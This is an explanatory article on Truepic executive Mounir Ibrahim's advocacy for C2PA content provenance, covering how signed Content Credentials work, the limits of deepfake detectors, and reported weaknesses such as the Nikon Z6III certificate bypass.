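# Mounir Ibrahim's public case for content provenance

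## Who Mounir Ibrahim is and how signed images work

Mounir Ibrahim is a former US diplomat who runs communications and public affairs at Truepic, a San Diego company that sells software for authenticating photographs and videos. In Congress, in the press and at conferences, he argues for content provenance, a record of where a photo, video or audio file came from and how it was made and edited. He reasons that fakes are becoming too good to catch one by one, so people with genuine pictures need a way to prove where those pictures came from.

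Ibrahim was a Foreign Service officer from 2009 to 2017. The Tech Policy Press contributor biography *Mounir Ibrahim* lists postings in Damascus, Washington, Istanbul, Bogota and the US Mission to the United Nations in New York, and work advising ambassadors and cabinet members on Syria, where Ibrahim's argument about images begins.

Ibrahim's titles at Truepic have changed more than the work. Sticha (2019), in *Together Against Disinformation*, a post on a US government blog, introduced Ibrahim as vice president of strategic initiatives and a trainer at a workshop on disinformation in Cyprus. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mounir Ibrahim*, an undated biography, gives the title as vice president of public affairs and impact. Ibrahim was an executive vice president by November 2023, and MIT Technology Review's *Mounir Ibrahim*, a speaker's biography for a 2025 conference, lists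 the same rank. Ibrahim is now Chief Communications Officer and Head of Public Affairs, according to the November 2026 version of Truepic's *Our story*. None of these is an engineering job, and Ibrahim's degrees are in international relations and international affairs, so the technical documents are a better guide to how signing works than Ibrahim's speeches.

### Truepic and the C2PA standard

Truepic was founded in 2016 and released its first product in 2017, though one source gives an earlier date. Ibrahim (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to senators, dated the company's work from 2015. Truepic (2023) gave 2016 as the founding year, as did Qualcomm's *Trust what you see* (2024), an interview with Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor. The best evidence is Xconomy's *Fake Photo Blocker*, a news report published when the app debuted in 2017, which said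 that Craig Stack had founded the start-up the year before. None of these accounts explains the 2015 date.

Truepic's first app, as Xconomy described it, sent every picture to a Truepic server, which kept a copy and assigned a six-digit code. The code appeared on the picture with a web address where a doubtful viewer could look up the original. Truepic advertised this as blockchain technology. The weakness of this design is that every check runs through one company's server. Truepic later moved to a method that puts the proof inside the file, where any compatible program can read it.

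Truepic now sells mainly to businesses that pay out money based on photographs. Its Vision service lets an insurer or lender request, collect and review pictures instead of sending an inspector, and its Lens software kit lets a company build the secure camera into its own app. Truepic's *Newsroom* shows that its customers in 2026 included Canadian insurers, home and construction lenders, users of the data firm Verisk's claims software, and the phone-case maker OtterBox. Truepic authenticated images in more than 100,000 OtterBox warranty claims in four months. Truepic (2026) used the language of insurance rather than journalism, calling itself a leader in "Visual Risk Intelligence".

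Truepic's public role depends on the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a name used for both the body and the open technical standard it publishes. C2PA (2021) announced its formation in February of that year with six founders: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. The coalition merged the technical work of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance paper by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, shows that Truepic was still on the steering committee in January 2025, beside Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. Truepic lists Adobe, Sony and Microsoft's venture fund M12 among its investors. Anyone may use the standard without a licence fee, but Truepic earns its money from a supported commercial version and from services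 built on it, so Ibrahim has a commercial interest in the policy he recommends.

### One photo of a damaged car

A driver with a dented door, for example, might have an insurer that has built Lens into its claims app. The driver opens the app and photographs the door.

The software first gathers statements about the picture, called assertions in the standard. In the C2PA specification's example of a phone photo, these include details of the camera, the GPS location, a thumbnail and the data that tie the record to the image. Truepic also tests the phone's readings before accepting them. Sherif Hanna, then a Truepic vice president, told the Mack Institute at the Wharton School that the company ran more than twenty checks, including one for whether the phone was faking its location. These checks matter because signing a record does not correct a wrong time or place.

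Next the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of three hash functions the standard permits, always returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash.

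The record contains a hash, h = H(x), where H is the hash function and x is the image data, excluding the part of the file that will hold the record. C2PA (2025) calls this entry a hard binding and requires one in every standard record. The software also hashes each assertion, including the hard binding, and lists those hashes in a short document called the claim. If someone alters the image, it no longer matches h, and if they alter h, the time or the location, the altered entry no longer matches the claim.

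A digital signature protects the claim itself. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, and uses the private one, which stays secret, to compute a signature from the claim: s = Sign(private key, claim). Anyone can then use the public key to run Verify(public key, claim, s), which succeeds only if the private key produced s from exactly that claim. Qualcomm explained that on phones with its Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, Truepic's software can sign in a walled-off part of the processor, which makes the private key harder to steal. Creating and signing the record as the camera takes the picture is called point-of-capture signing, and Truepic's business depends on it.

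A public key is only a number, and a forger can make one too. So a certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants, issues a certificate stating whose key it is. Web browsers use the same system to check that a bank's site belongs to the bank. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts, and C2PA's *FAQs* say that a product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before a listed authority will issue it a certificate. Truepic said in 2023 that it had set up the first authority built for this purpose and had connected it to Lens, so the same company can supply the camera and vouch for it. The certificate identifies the product or company that signed, not the driver, and the core standard leaves out people's identities to protect their privacy.

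A certificate can expire before an insurance dispute is settled, so the app gets a time stamp from a time-stamping authority to confirm that this exact record existed at a given moment. A phone without a connection can still sign and get the time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

The finished record, with its assertions, claim and signature, is called the photo's Content Credentials. The name also refers to the label that displays the record, usually a small icon on the picture that viewers can open to see the details.

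At the insurer, a clerk crops the photo in a program that supports the standard. The program writes a second record with a new hash and signature, notes the crop, and lists the driver's original as an "ingredient" of the new file. The cropped file no longer contains all the original pixels, so nobody can recompute the first hash from it. The editing program checks the original when importing it and records the result, and later viewers have to rely on that recorded result, as C2PA says in its explainer.

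Finally, the insurer's software checks the chain. It recomputes the hashes, tests the signature, follows the certificate back to an authority on the list and checks whether the authority has revoked it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Validating manifests*, the manual for a widely used set of open-source tools, lists three possible results. "Invalid" means that something failed. "Valid" means that the record is intact and the signature is good. "Trusted", the result for the driver's photo, means that the signer is also on the checker's list.

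If someone changes one pixel of the dent and leaves the record in place, the software computes H(x) again, gets a number unrelated to h, and reports Invalid, with an error code for a data hash mismatch. It cannot report which pixel changed or whether the change mattered. A messaging app that shrinks the photo to save bandwidth causes the same failure as a fraudster who paints in a second dent. Content Credentials are tamper-evident, meaning that anyone can still alter the picture, but the old record will no longer match it.

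A more careful fraudster would replace the old record with a new one for the altered picture and sign that, so all the hashes would match. But without a certificate from an authority on the list, the tools report the signer as untrusted, and the photo can rate no higher than Valid. To reach Trusted, the fraudster needs an approved signer's key or some way of getting a false picture into an approved camera.

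Removing the record altogether is much easier. It is stored in the file beside the image data, and many programs drop it when they save a copy. Ibrahim told the senators in 2023 that most social media platforms did so too. A check then returns no verdict, just as it would for any of the billions of photos that never had a record. C2PA's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it from the picture itself, using a hidden mark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. This works only if the signer set it up beforehand.

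A missing record means different things to different viewers. The insurer asked for a signed photo, so it can refuse an unsigned one. Someone who comes across the same picture on a social network doesn't have that reason to be suspicious. The NSA paper warns against treating unsigned media as less trustworthy for that reason alone, since people may withhold the information for privacy or lack the equipment to record it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

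### Detection and watermarks

Detection involves examining a finished file for signs that someone generated or altered it, such as inconsistent lighting or statistical traces that an image generator leaves in the pixels. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the picture, so it can work on the unsigned photo from the social network and on pictures that predate signing. The result is only an estimate, and people who make fakes can study the detectors and adapt. The NSA paper calls this a cat-and-mouse game, but expects detection to remain necessary because not everyone who makes or shares media will disclose its origins. Truepic has a stake in detection too. In 2018 it acquired the technology of Fourandsix, a photo-forensics firm, and said that the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid would help it develop a product for spotting fraud in existing photos.

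A watermark here means a signal hidden in the image or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform strips everything else from the file. Reading it requires a suitable decoder. In the 2023 statement, Ibrahim objected that if one company keeps the decoder private, other platforms cannot read the mark, and if the company publishes it, bad actors could remove marks or add false ones. The C2PA standard uses watermarks in a more limited way, where the hidden signal can point to a stored, signed record that contains the evidence.

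### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if the driver made the dent with a hammer, every check described above would still succeed, because the checks concern only the file and its signer. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". In the statement to the senators, Ibrahim likewise compared Content Credentials to a nutrition label on food, which people read before deciding, and said that they were not "instant indicators of truth or falsehood".

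The hash does not cover a caption posted beside a picture, so a signed photo of a dented door in San Diego can circulate, with its signature intact, as damage from a riot in another city. Even a description inside the record is only the signer's claim. But if the phone's readings were accurate and the driver chose to include them, a viewer can compare the caption with the recorded time and place and see that a photo of last year's accident was not taken this morning.

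## Ibrahim's argument for proving what is real

Ibrahim's argument starts from genuine footage that governments called fake. He was working at the US embassy in Damascus when the Arab Spring began, and he told a House subcommittee in November 2023 that he had seen attackers beat protesters who were trying to film the violence on their phones. Later, as an adviser to two US ambassadors to the United Nations, he saw similar pictures from conflict zones reach the Security Council, where some countries and other critics regularly dismissed them as fakes. Ibrahim names no particular video or country in the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), so his account is hard to check. But Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group WITNESS, told the same hearing that his organisation frequently saw people dismiss important real footage by claiming that AI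 had made it.

Ibrahim called this tactic the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when real evidence is easy to dismiss as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term, and Ibrahim cited their paper on deepfakes in his written statement to senators three weeks later. The liar doesn't have to make a fake. The denials Ibrahim described date from his diplomatic career, which ended in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes. Better image generators make such denials more believable because people now know that a convincing fake is possible.

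Detecting fakes is a weak way to answer someone who denies that a genuine video is real. Suppose a protester's genuine video comes before the Security Council, a delegate calls it fake, and a detector finds no sign of manipulation. The delegate can reply that the fake is too good for the detector to catch. That reply becomes more plausible as fakes improve. If the detector wrongly flags the video, it supports the delegate's false claim. A detector that never made mistakes and that everyone trusted would settle the question, so Ibrahim's argument depends on detectors remaining imperfect.

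A record signed at the point of capture gives the protester positive evidence. The delegate would then have to explain how a forger stole a signing key or deceived the phone, which is harder than calling the video fake. But the record only helps against the charge that someone fabricated or altered the video. The delegate could still claim that the protesters staged the scene, or that somebody else fired the shots.

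### Why Ibrahim looked beyond detection

The earliest full version of the argument is an article for the World Economic Forum. Ibrahim (2020), in *To beat deepfakes, we need to prove what is real*, began with a mismatch: people relied on images more than ever and trusted them less than ever. The world was taking about 1.2 trillion photos and videos a year, and people were using them to buy goods, choose dates, vote, settle insurance claims and respond to atrocities. Yet Ibrahim saw no sustainable way to detect fakes in real time and at scale, for three reasons:

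- Sharing a picture online usually strips or changes its metadata, the attached details such as date and place, and a detector can't recover them.
- Platforms compress and resize pictures, which destroys the fine traces that a detector looks for in the pixels.
- Once a detection method becomes widely available, forgers find a way around it.

On social media, a false picture spreads within seconds, and a later correction has to compete with what viewers already want to believe. Ibrahim concluded that since the world could not prove what was fake, "it must prove what is real", and should do so when the camera takes the picture. He wanted phone makers to build a "verified" mode into their ordinary camera apps, because a separate app would never reach enough people.

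Ibrahim's first reason also counts against his own proposal, because a platform that strips metadata will strip a signed record too, as most did in 2023. His argument therefore works for the public only if platforms stop stripping these records. An insurer avoids the problem because it can receive the file directly through its own app.

Truepic's Sherif Hanna told the Mack Institute that establishing which photos are true was a better strategy than getting better at spotting fakes, so this was the company's position as well as Ibrahim's. A 2026 commentary from Poynter, a US journalism institute, also called for labelling what is real. It modelled this on the legal chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

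At the House hearing, Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, asked Ibrahim how detecting deepfakes differed from authenticating content. Ibrahim said that detection happens after the fact, when a system examines a video and returns a result. Authentication, he said, happens as the phone takes the picture and attaches the time, date and location in hashed form, which made it "a proactive measure versus a reactive measure".

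The proactive method is much more demanding for the person filming, who needs the right camera and has to turn the feature on before anything happens. The protesters Ibrahim saw in Damascus had no such camera, and signing an old file today can't show when it was made. People can at least use reactive methods to examine old and unsigned pictures.

Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher, used the same two terms a year later at a Senate hearing on fraud. He called proactive signing the only technology that worked at the scale of billions of uploads a day, but also wanted reactive tools to clean up what it missed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, 2025). Truepic lists Farid as an adviser, so he is not a disinterested witness. Ibrahim has moved towards the same position. In 2020 he wrote as though detection would not work,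 in 2024 he left the subject to Farid, and in 2025 he listed detection among the defensive tools that companies were exploring.

### An open standard that photographers can choose to use

In his November 2023 Senate statement, Ibrahim described people constantly compressing, editing, downloading and reposting media, and argued that every program along the way must be able to read a file's provenance record and add to it. This is his main reason for preferring an open standard to a closed watermark. Other platforms can't read a closed watermark unless its owner publishes the decoder, which also helps forgers. A forger who added a false "AI" mark to a genuine video would give a liar apparent evidence that the video was fake.

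Digital signatures solve half of this problem, because people can check one without being able to forge it. They do nothing to prevent removal.

Ibrahim objected to relying on watermarks alone. At the House hearing, he had suggested that AI models could mark their output so that police could trace abusive images. In written answers after the 2024 hearing, he told Senator Brian Schatz that watermarks and digital fingerprints could complement Content Credentials.

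The hope behind the open standard is that signing will become as ordinary as secure web browsing. Ibrahim made this comparison in a 2021 opinion article in The Hill, *To defend democracy, we must protect truth online*, written with Ashish Jaiman, who worked on disinformation and deepfakes at Microsoft. They compared provenance to Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the 1990s technology that protects data travelling between a browser and a website and that made people willing to shop online. They imagined that pictures would carry a label, similar to a browser's lock symbol, that viewers could click for details.

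The comparison with a browser's lock icon is technically sound, since both systems rely on a shared standard and on certificate authorities. But a browser can warn people away from an insecure shop, which gives the shop a strong reason to adopt the technology. Someone who posts an unsigned photo on a social network faces no such penalty. People can also easily misread the lock, because a fraudulent shop can have a secure connection. Ibrahim later compared provenance to a nutrition label, which is a more modest claim.

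Ibrahim has always wanted signing to be optional for genuine photos. In the 2023 Senate statement, he wrote that Truepic did not think signing should even be the default, and compared it to choosing a camera's portrait mode. When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked in 2024 whether disclosure should stay voluntary, Ibrahim said yes for genuine photos. He described AI generators differently, as an assembly line that signs everything it produces.

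The main reason for leaving the choice to photographers is privacy. A record of exactly where and when someone filmed could lead the police to a protester, and Gregory warned the House hearing that governments could misuse provenance for surveillance. But a protester who leaves out the location loses the best way to rebut a claim that the video comes from another city.

The choice to sign content could also become less free over time. Ibrahim told Senator Marsha Blackburn that social media companies could design their algorithms to show people transparent content "without suppressing anything else". But moving one post up in a ranked feed moves another down, so if platforms did this, a protester who kept signing turned off for safety would reach fewer people.

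### What Ibrahim asks of platforms and government

Ibrahim's firmest demand is that platforms stop removing provenance records. In his 2023 Senate statement, he argued that platforms and browsers "must not strip" Content Credentials from genuine photos, because the photographer has chosen to add them. After the 2024 hearing, Luján asked in writing whether platforms should have to display the information or be free to choose. Ibrahim replied that passing it on to viewers was "essential" and that platforms should always make clear whether a picture came from a camera or from AI, though they could decide whether to show the time and place. He did not say whether the law should require this. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who answered a similar question, supported a mandate.

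His requests to government have become more specific and more expensive. In 2021 Ibrahim and Jaiman asked legislators to take part in bodies such as C2PA and help provenance spread. In November 2023 Ibrahim told the House that legislation could be powerful, and suggested that government sign its own communications to make it harder to impersonate. He also wanted agencies such as the National Science Foundation to pay for research into how to display and explain credentials.

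By 2024 Ibrahim was proposing public awareness campaigns, industry forums on fraud, and grants or tax incentives for companies that invest in preventing it. He also suggested funding agencies such as the Small Business Administration and FEMA to adopt fraud-prevention technology, because their programmes often resemble private business. He presented the incentives as an alternative to new mandates. He told Blackburn that the European Union's AI Act might go too far for an American audience, and preferred to start with best practices agreed among the G7 or G20 countries.

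Several of these proposals would create customers for Truepic. The grants would help companies buy the kind of service it sells, and FEMA and the Small Business Administration would use such services much as insurers and lenders do. The research funding is easier to defend as a public benefit, because independent researchers could find that viewers ignore or misunderstand the labels.

### The "zero trust" premise

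Zero trust is the computer security rule of trusting nothing until it has been verified. The phrase does not appear in Ibrahim's 2020 article, the 2021 op-ed, either statement from November 2023, his 2024 testimony or his 2025 essay, although the rule seems a natural premise for his argument. He may have used the phrase elsewhere, as the Tech Policy Press biography also mentions a TEDx talk and writing for the Wall Street Journal.

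The evidence connects the phrase to Truepic rather than to Ibrahim personally. In a September 2023 post, Truepic called zero trust a cornerstone of cybersecurity and invited readers to think about it "in the context of media". Maggie Munts, now Truepic's chief of staff, wrote *Zero Trust and Visual Vulnerability* (2022) as a master's student at Columbia University. She described an internet moving towards a "zero-trust paradigm", with synthetic media everywhere and impossible to tell from the real thing. She recommended provenance technology to companies but did not mention Ibrahim.

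WITNESS (2020) applied the phrase "zero trust" to deepfakes before Munts or Truepic did. It reported that participants in its work on deepfakes in South-East Asia saw a "zero trust" world as the biggest threat, especially to elections and journalism. They meant a world in which nobody believes anything, while Truepic was recommending a habit of checking.

An insurer can follow the zero-trust rule by refusing unsigned photos. If the public did the same, it would reject almost all the real footage in existence, including everything the protesters filmed in Damascus, and liars would hardly need to claim that real footage was fake. Ibrahim's argument depends only on the weaker premise that people can no longer tell whether a picture is real by looking at it. His support for voluntary signing also fits badly with a rule that treats every unsigned picture as untrustworthy.

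### From defending democracy to preventing fraud

Ibrahim's claims for the technology have become more modest. In 2021 he and Jaiman wanted tools to "prove what is true rather than detect what is fake", and wrote that the sealed information "cannot be altered". Both statements overstated what signing can do. By November 2023 Ibrahim was calling the standard tamper-evident and describing credentials as a prompt to look into a picture's history before making an important decision. In 2024 he told senators that credentials were not "stamps of blind trust".

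The modest version of Ibrahim's argument is easier to defend, but it would help the diplomats at the Security Council less. A good provenance record could support a claim about when and where a phone took a video, but the diplomats would still have to argue about what the video showed.

The claim has also expanded to cover AI-generated media. The 2021 op-ed was about genuine photos and videos, but in April 2023 Truepic helped the company Revel.ai and the author Nina Schick release a deepfake that carried Content Credentials. By late 2024 Truepic was supplying the certificate authority behind the signatures on ChatGPT's images. So a credential no longer suggests that a picture is a real photograph, and viewers have to read its contents. Poynter's commentary argued against putting the effort into AI labels, because bad actors strip them. Ibrahim accepts that people with open-source models will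 avoid labels, but thinks it is still worth helping those who want to be transparent.

Since 2023 Ibrahim has regularly said there is no "silver bullet". In the Senate statement that year he named two obstacles, adoption and education, and thought education might be the larger. After the 2024 hearing he described another weakness, the rebroadcast attack, in which someone photographs a screen showing a false picture. The camera then signs an accurate time and place for a deceptive image. Ibrahim said Truepic could catch this with images, but that preventing it with audio was "incredibly difficult".

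Provenance also does little about sexual deepfakes, which Ibrahim told the House hearing were the main problem with generative AI. Gregory pointed out at the same hearing that it often doesn't matter whether such an image is real or fake, because it harms the victim either way.

The purpose of the argument has shifted too. The 2021 op-ed opened with President Biden's inaugural address and presented provenance as a defence of democracy. In 2024 Ibrahim told senators about scams, insurance claims and checks on companies that buy credit reports. In *Digital Authenticity Can Power Economic Growth*, Ibrahim (2025) argued that authentication could speed up business and government as well as improve safety, and cited shorter processing times for warranty claims. That November he discussed business fraud with Amber Jaycocks of Dun & Bradstreet, a Truepic partner, on the NatSec Tech podcast episode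 *Amber Jaycocks and Mounir Ibrahim on AI Created Visuals* (2025).

This is a change of emphasis. Ibrahim had already mentioned insurance claims and loans in 2020, and the senators chose fraud as the subject of the 2024 hearing. But he also gave a commercial explanation, telling Senator John Hickenlooper that insurers and similar businesses were adopting provenance because they could not compete without reliable pictures. Marketplaces, dating sites and other consumer platforms, he said, had lacked financial incentives or consequences.

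Ibrahim repeated some of his earlier overstatement when he made the business case. In the 2025 essay he again said that provenance was not a silver bullet, but he also wrote that lenders and insurers had often lacked assurance that images "accurately reflect the reality" a borrower or claimant presents, and that authentication closes the gap. Authentication does not fully close it, because an insurer with a signed photo of a dented door still has to find out how the door got dented.

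## Whether signing is more reliable than detecting fakes

A signed photo from a well-protected phone is stronger evidence than any detector's score. But most pictures online have no signed record, and of the two methods, only detection can assess those.

That is the best case for detection, because the unsigned files include nearly everything made by people who want to deceive, who have no reason to attach an honest record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, calls detectors the main line of defence against people who misuse open-source or custom-built image generators. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has reason to favour signing, which gives the admission some weight.

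Sam Gregory of WITNESS argued for detection on the same House panel as Ibrahim in 2023. In the House Oversight Committee transcript, he described a "continuing need for after-the-fact detection" and asked for federal research money to improve it. He said the existing tools were unreliable at scale and across the many ways of making a deepfake, and that the journalists, human rights workers and election officials who most needed them couldn't get them. Spencer Overton, a law professor on the panel, added that early studies had found higher error rates for videos showing people of colour.

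Hany Farid, who wanted both signing and detection, told senators in 2024 that experts could work out whether a file was fake given enough time. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, the Tech Policy Press record of the hearing, quotes his estimate that a social media post has a half-life of 30 to 60 seconds. An insurer with a week to settle a claim can wait for a forensic examination, but that is too slow for someone scrolling through a feed.

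### How accurate detectors are

At the 2023 House hearing, David Doermann, a computer scientist and former programme manager at the Pentagon research agency DARPA, put the reliability of deepfake detection at "85 percent maybe". A year later Farid told the senators to expect 90 to 95% "on a good day" for material found in the wild. Both figures were experts' estimates and are now out of date, since the generators and the detectors have changed.

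Microsoft's more recent figure is also partly a guess. Young and colleagues speculate that the company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse. The Microsoft team reports that precision on difficult images was below 70%, meaning that more than three in ten "fake" verdicts were wrong. The team cites *A Sanity Check for AI-Generated Image Detection*, a peer-reviewed benchmark by Shilin Yan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

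Deliberate attacks lower detection rates further. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. Microsoft had some success defending against such attacks. In its experiments, one type of attack worked 41% of the time, but only 2% after the team trained the detector on the attackers' images. The team expects such training to stop the less sophisticated attackers.

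For the liar's dividend, the more important error is calling a real picture fake. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, measured this error in spring 2026. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic images of the US-Iran war from news organisations and Google Earth. They used AI to make two more versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, for example by showing a ship hit by a missile. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest versions of five detection tools and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

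| Tool | Real images called AI | Lightly edited images called AI | Heavily altered images called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |

The tools labeled real images AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13.33% of the time. ScamAI had the highest rate, at 40%. The two tools that made no mistakes on real images missed more of the heavily altered images than the others did, which suggests that they were less likely to label any image fake. (NewsGuard gives Hive's score on altered images as both 9 out of 15 and 73.33%, which would be 11 out of 15. Hive ranks fourth either way.) The tools' verdicts were not unanimous on 35 of the 45 images.

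The audit included only fifteen real images. A tool that wrongly flagged one real photo in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score, so the audit can't establish that Hive and Sightengine are safe. Paid versions might also do better. But the images were the kind that people argue about. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all mislead a detector, and that news photos from conflict zones often have several of these features.

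Blachez and colleagues also describe a case similar to the one Ibrahim worries about. After rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detector Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Comparison with other pictures of the café showed that the video was real. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that blurred the background.

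Young and colleagues argue that as detectors improve, people will trust them more, so the remaining errors will do more damage. They conclude that only a digital signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against a claim that a real picture is fake. This is Ibrahim's central argument, and the evidence supports him on this point.

### Small error rates at a large scale

Doermann told the House hearing that even an algorithm that was right 99.9% of the time would produce an almost prohibitive number of false alarms on a major platform. Real pictures greatly outnumber fakes, so even a small error rate on the real ones produces many false alarms.

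To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people upload 100 million pictures and 1% of them are synthetic. That makes 1 million synthetic pictures and 99 million real ones. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time on both kinds will correctly flag 999,000 synthetic pictures and wrongly flag 99,000 real ones. With less accurate detectors, the false alarms soon outnumber the correct flags:

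| Accuracy on both kinds | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 95% | 950,000 | 4.95 million | 16% |
| 85% | 850,000 | 14.85 million | 5% |

In general, if *p* is the synthetic share of uploads and *a* is the detector's accuracy, the share of flags that are right is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). This share depends heavily on *p*. If half of all uploads were synthetic, 85% of the 85% detector's flags would be right, though it would also miss 7.5 million fakes. Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually, so this objection to detection should weaken over time, though it will still matter to anyone whose real photo gets flagged.

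Signatures don't produce errors of this kind, because two different files will not share a hash by chance. The number of false pictures with valid signatures therefore depends on how many people have found a way to cheat, not on how many pictures people upload. Genuine photos can still fail the check, for instance after a messaging app shrinks them. If viewers read "Invalid" as "fake", signing will produce false alarms too, possibly a great many.

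### How a false picture can get a good signature

The 2021 op-ed's claim that sealed information "cannot be altered" is stronger than what C2PA says in its security guidance. C2PA says only that tampering can be detected, and it does not protect the record from being removed. Even detecting tampering depends on an honest signer, a sound device and a checker who examines everything they should.

The simplest way around the system is to photograph a screen with a real camera, the rebroadcast attack that Ibrahim described to the Senate. Neal Krawetz, a computer-security researcher and the best-known critic of C2PA, has described a more technical attack. As the blogger Sean Goedecke summarises it, someone with a camera development kit can easily make a camera treat a supplied image as one it has just taken.

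Attackers can also steal or misuse a signing key. Young and colleagues explain that most devices have hardware that prevents the key from being copied, but much less protection against an unauthorised program using the key on the device. An attacker with such access can attach a validly signed but false statement that a camera took the picture. On most computers, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the record. Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect when someone has removed the system's protections and can confirm that the signing program is running unmodified.

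The Microsoft team concludes that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results, and that cameras need a secure enclave, like the walled-off area that Truepic's software can use on some Qualcomm chips. This favours Truepic's approach but is less encouraging for an open standard that accepts signatures from many kinds of device. C2PA has responded with security levels for certificates, but Young and colleagues note that there was still no guidance on how to show viewers those levels.

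An accurate record can mislead people too. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, and the tool would record that AI had edited it. If a website then reduces that record to an "AI" label, a real picture looks fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing the original picture and marking the edited area, so viewers can judge whether the change matters. A detector usually can't offer this. In the NewsGuard audit, the tools had no originals for comparison and classified between 27% and 93% of the lightly edited photos as AI-generated.

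### The Nikon Z6III

The clearest example of a device failure began in August 2025, when Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera, making it the first Nikon product to support the company's authenticity service. The service used the C2PA standard and was meant mainly for news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures.

Someone defeated the service within days. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, showed in early September that the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several shots into one picture, could bypass the authenticity check. He then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the result as an exact digital copy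 of the AI image, unlike an earlier attempt that involved photographing a picture. A check for photographed screens would therefore not have caught it.

Nobody broke the hash or the signature. The camera signed something it should have refused, and everything after that worked as designed.

Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel pointed out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates and didn't affect those already in cameras. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. These included certificates held by honest photographers.

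Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites kept accepting the false images. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025 and that the problem persisted for months afterwards. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on one of Horshack's AI images as valid, while another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

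When a detector misses a fake, usually no one knows. In the Nikon case, the manufacturer could name a specific fault and withdraw the certificates. That is an advantage of signing, but viewers benefit only when their tools act on the withdrawal.

### Krawetz's criticism of the standard

The Nikon image is one of four examples in the paper by Golaszewski and colleagues, who describe their work as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team is at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, but one author works at the US National Security Agency, which had recommended Content Credentials in guidance the year before.

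They argue that C2PA meets neither of its own two security goals, which are to detect tampering with the record and changes to the protected parts of the file. They say it also fails to meet three goals they add: the camera and the checker should agree on the time, approved checkers should agree with one another, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

Much of the argument depends on revocation. The standard makes it optional to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, because one method of checking can reveal which files someone is viewing. It also forbids using published lists of revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues consider those lists better for privacy. A forger with a stolen key can therefore keep producing pictures that pass verification even after the certificate is revoked.

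Two of the other examples concern time and place, the details a protester would most need. The signed data do not refer to the time stamp, so someone can replace the stamp, and the checking tools will display the new date without a warning. The researchers also changed the GPS location of a signed photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which had stored the location in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. An approved checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change.

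The last example is a picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State. It passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

These are serious faults, but they don't all support the broadest version of the claim. The researchers call the underlying cryptography "battle tested", and none of the four examples involves changing protected pixels while keeping the original signature valid. An attacker needs a compromised key, a faulty device or a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. Better rules and software could fix most of these faults. A detector's errors are harder to remove because the pixels may not show whether an image is fake.

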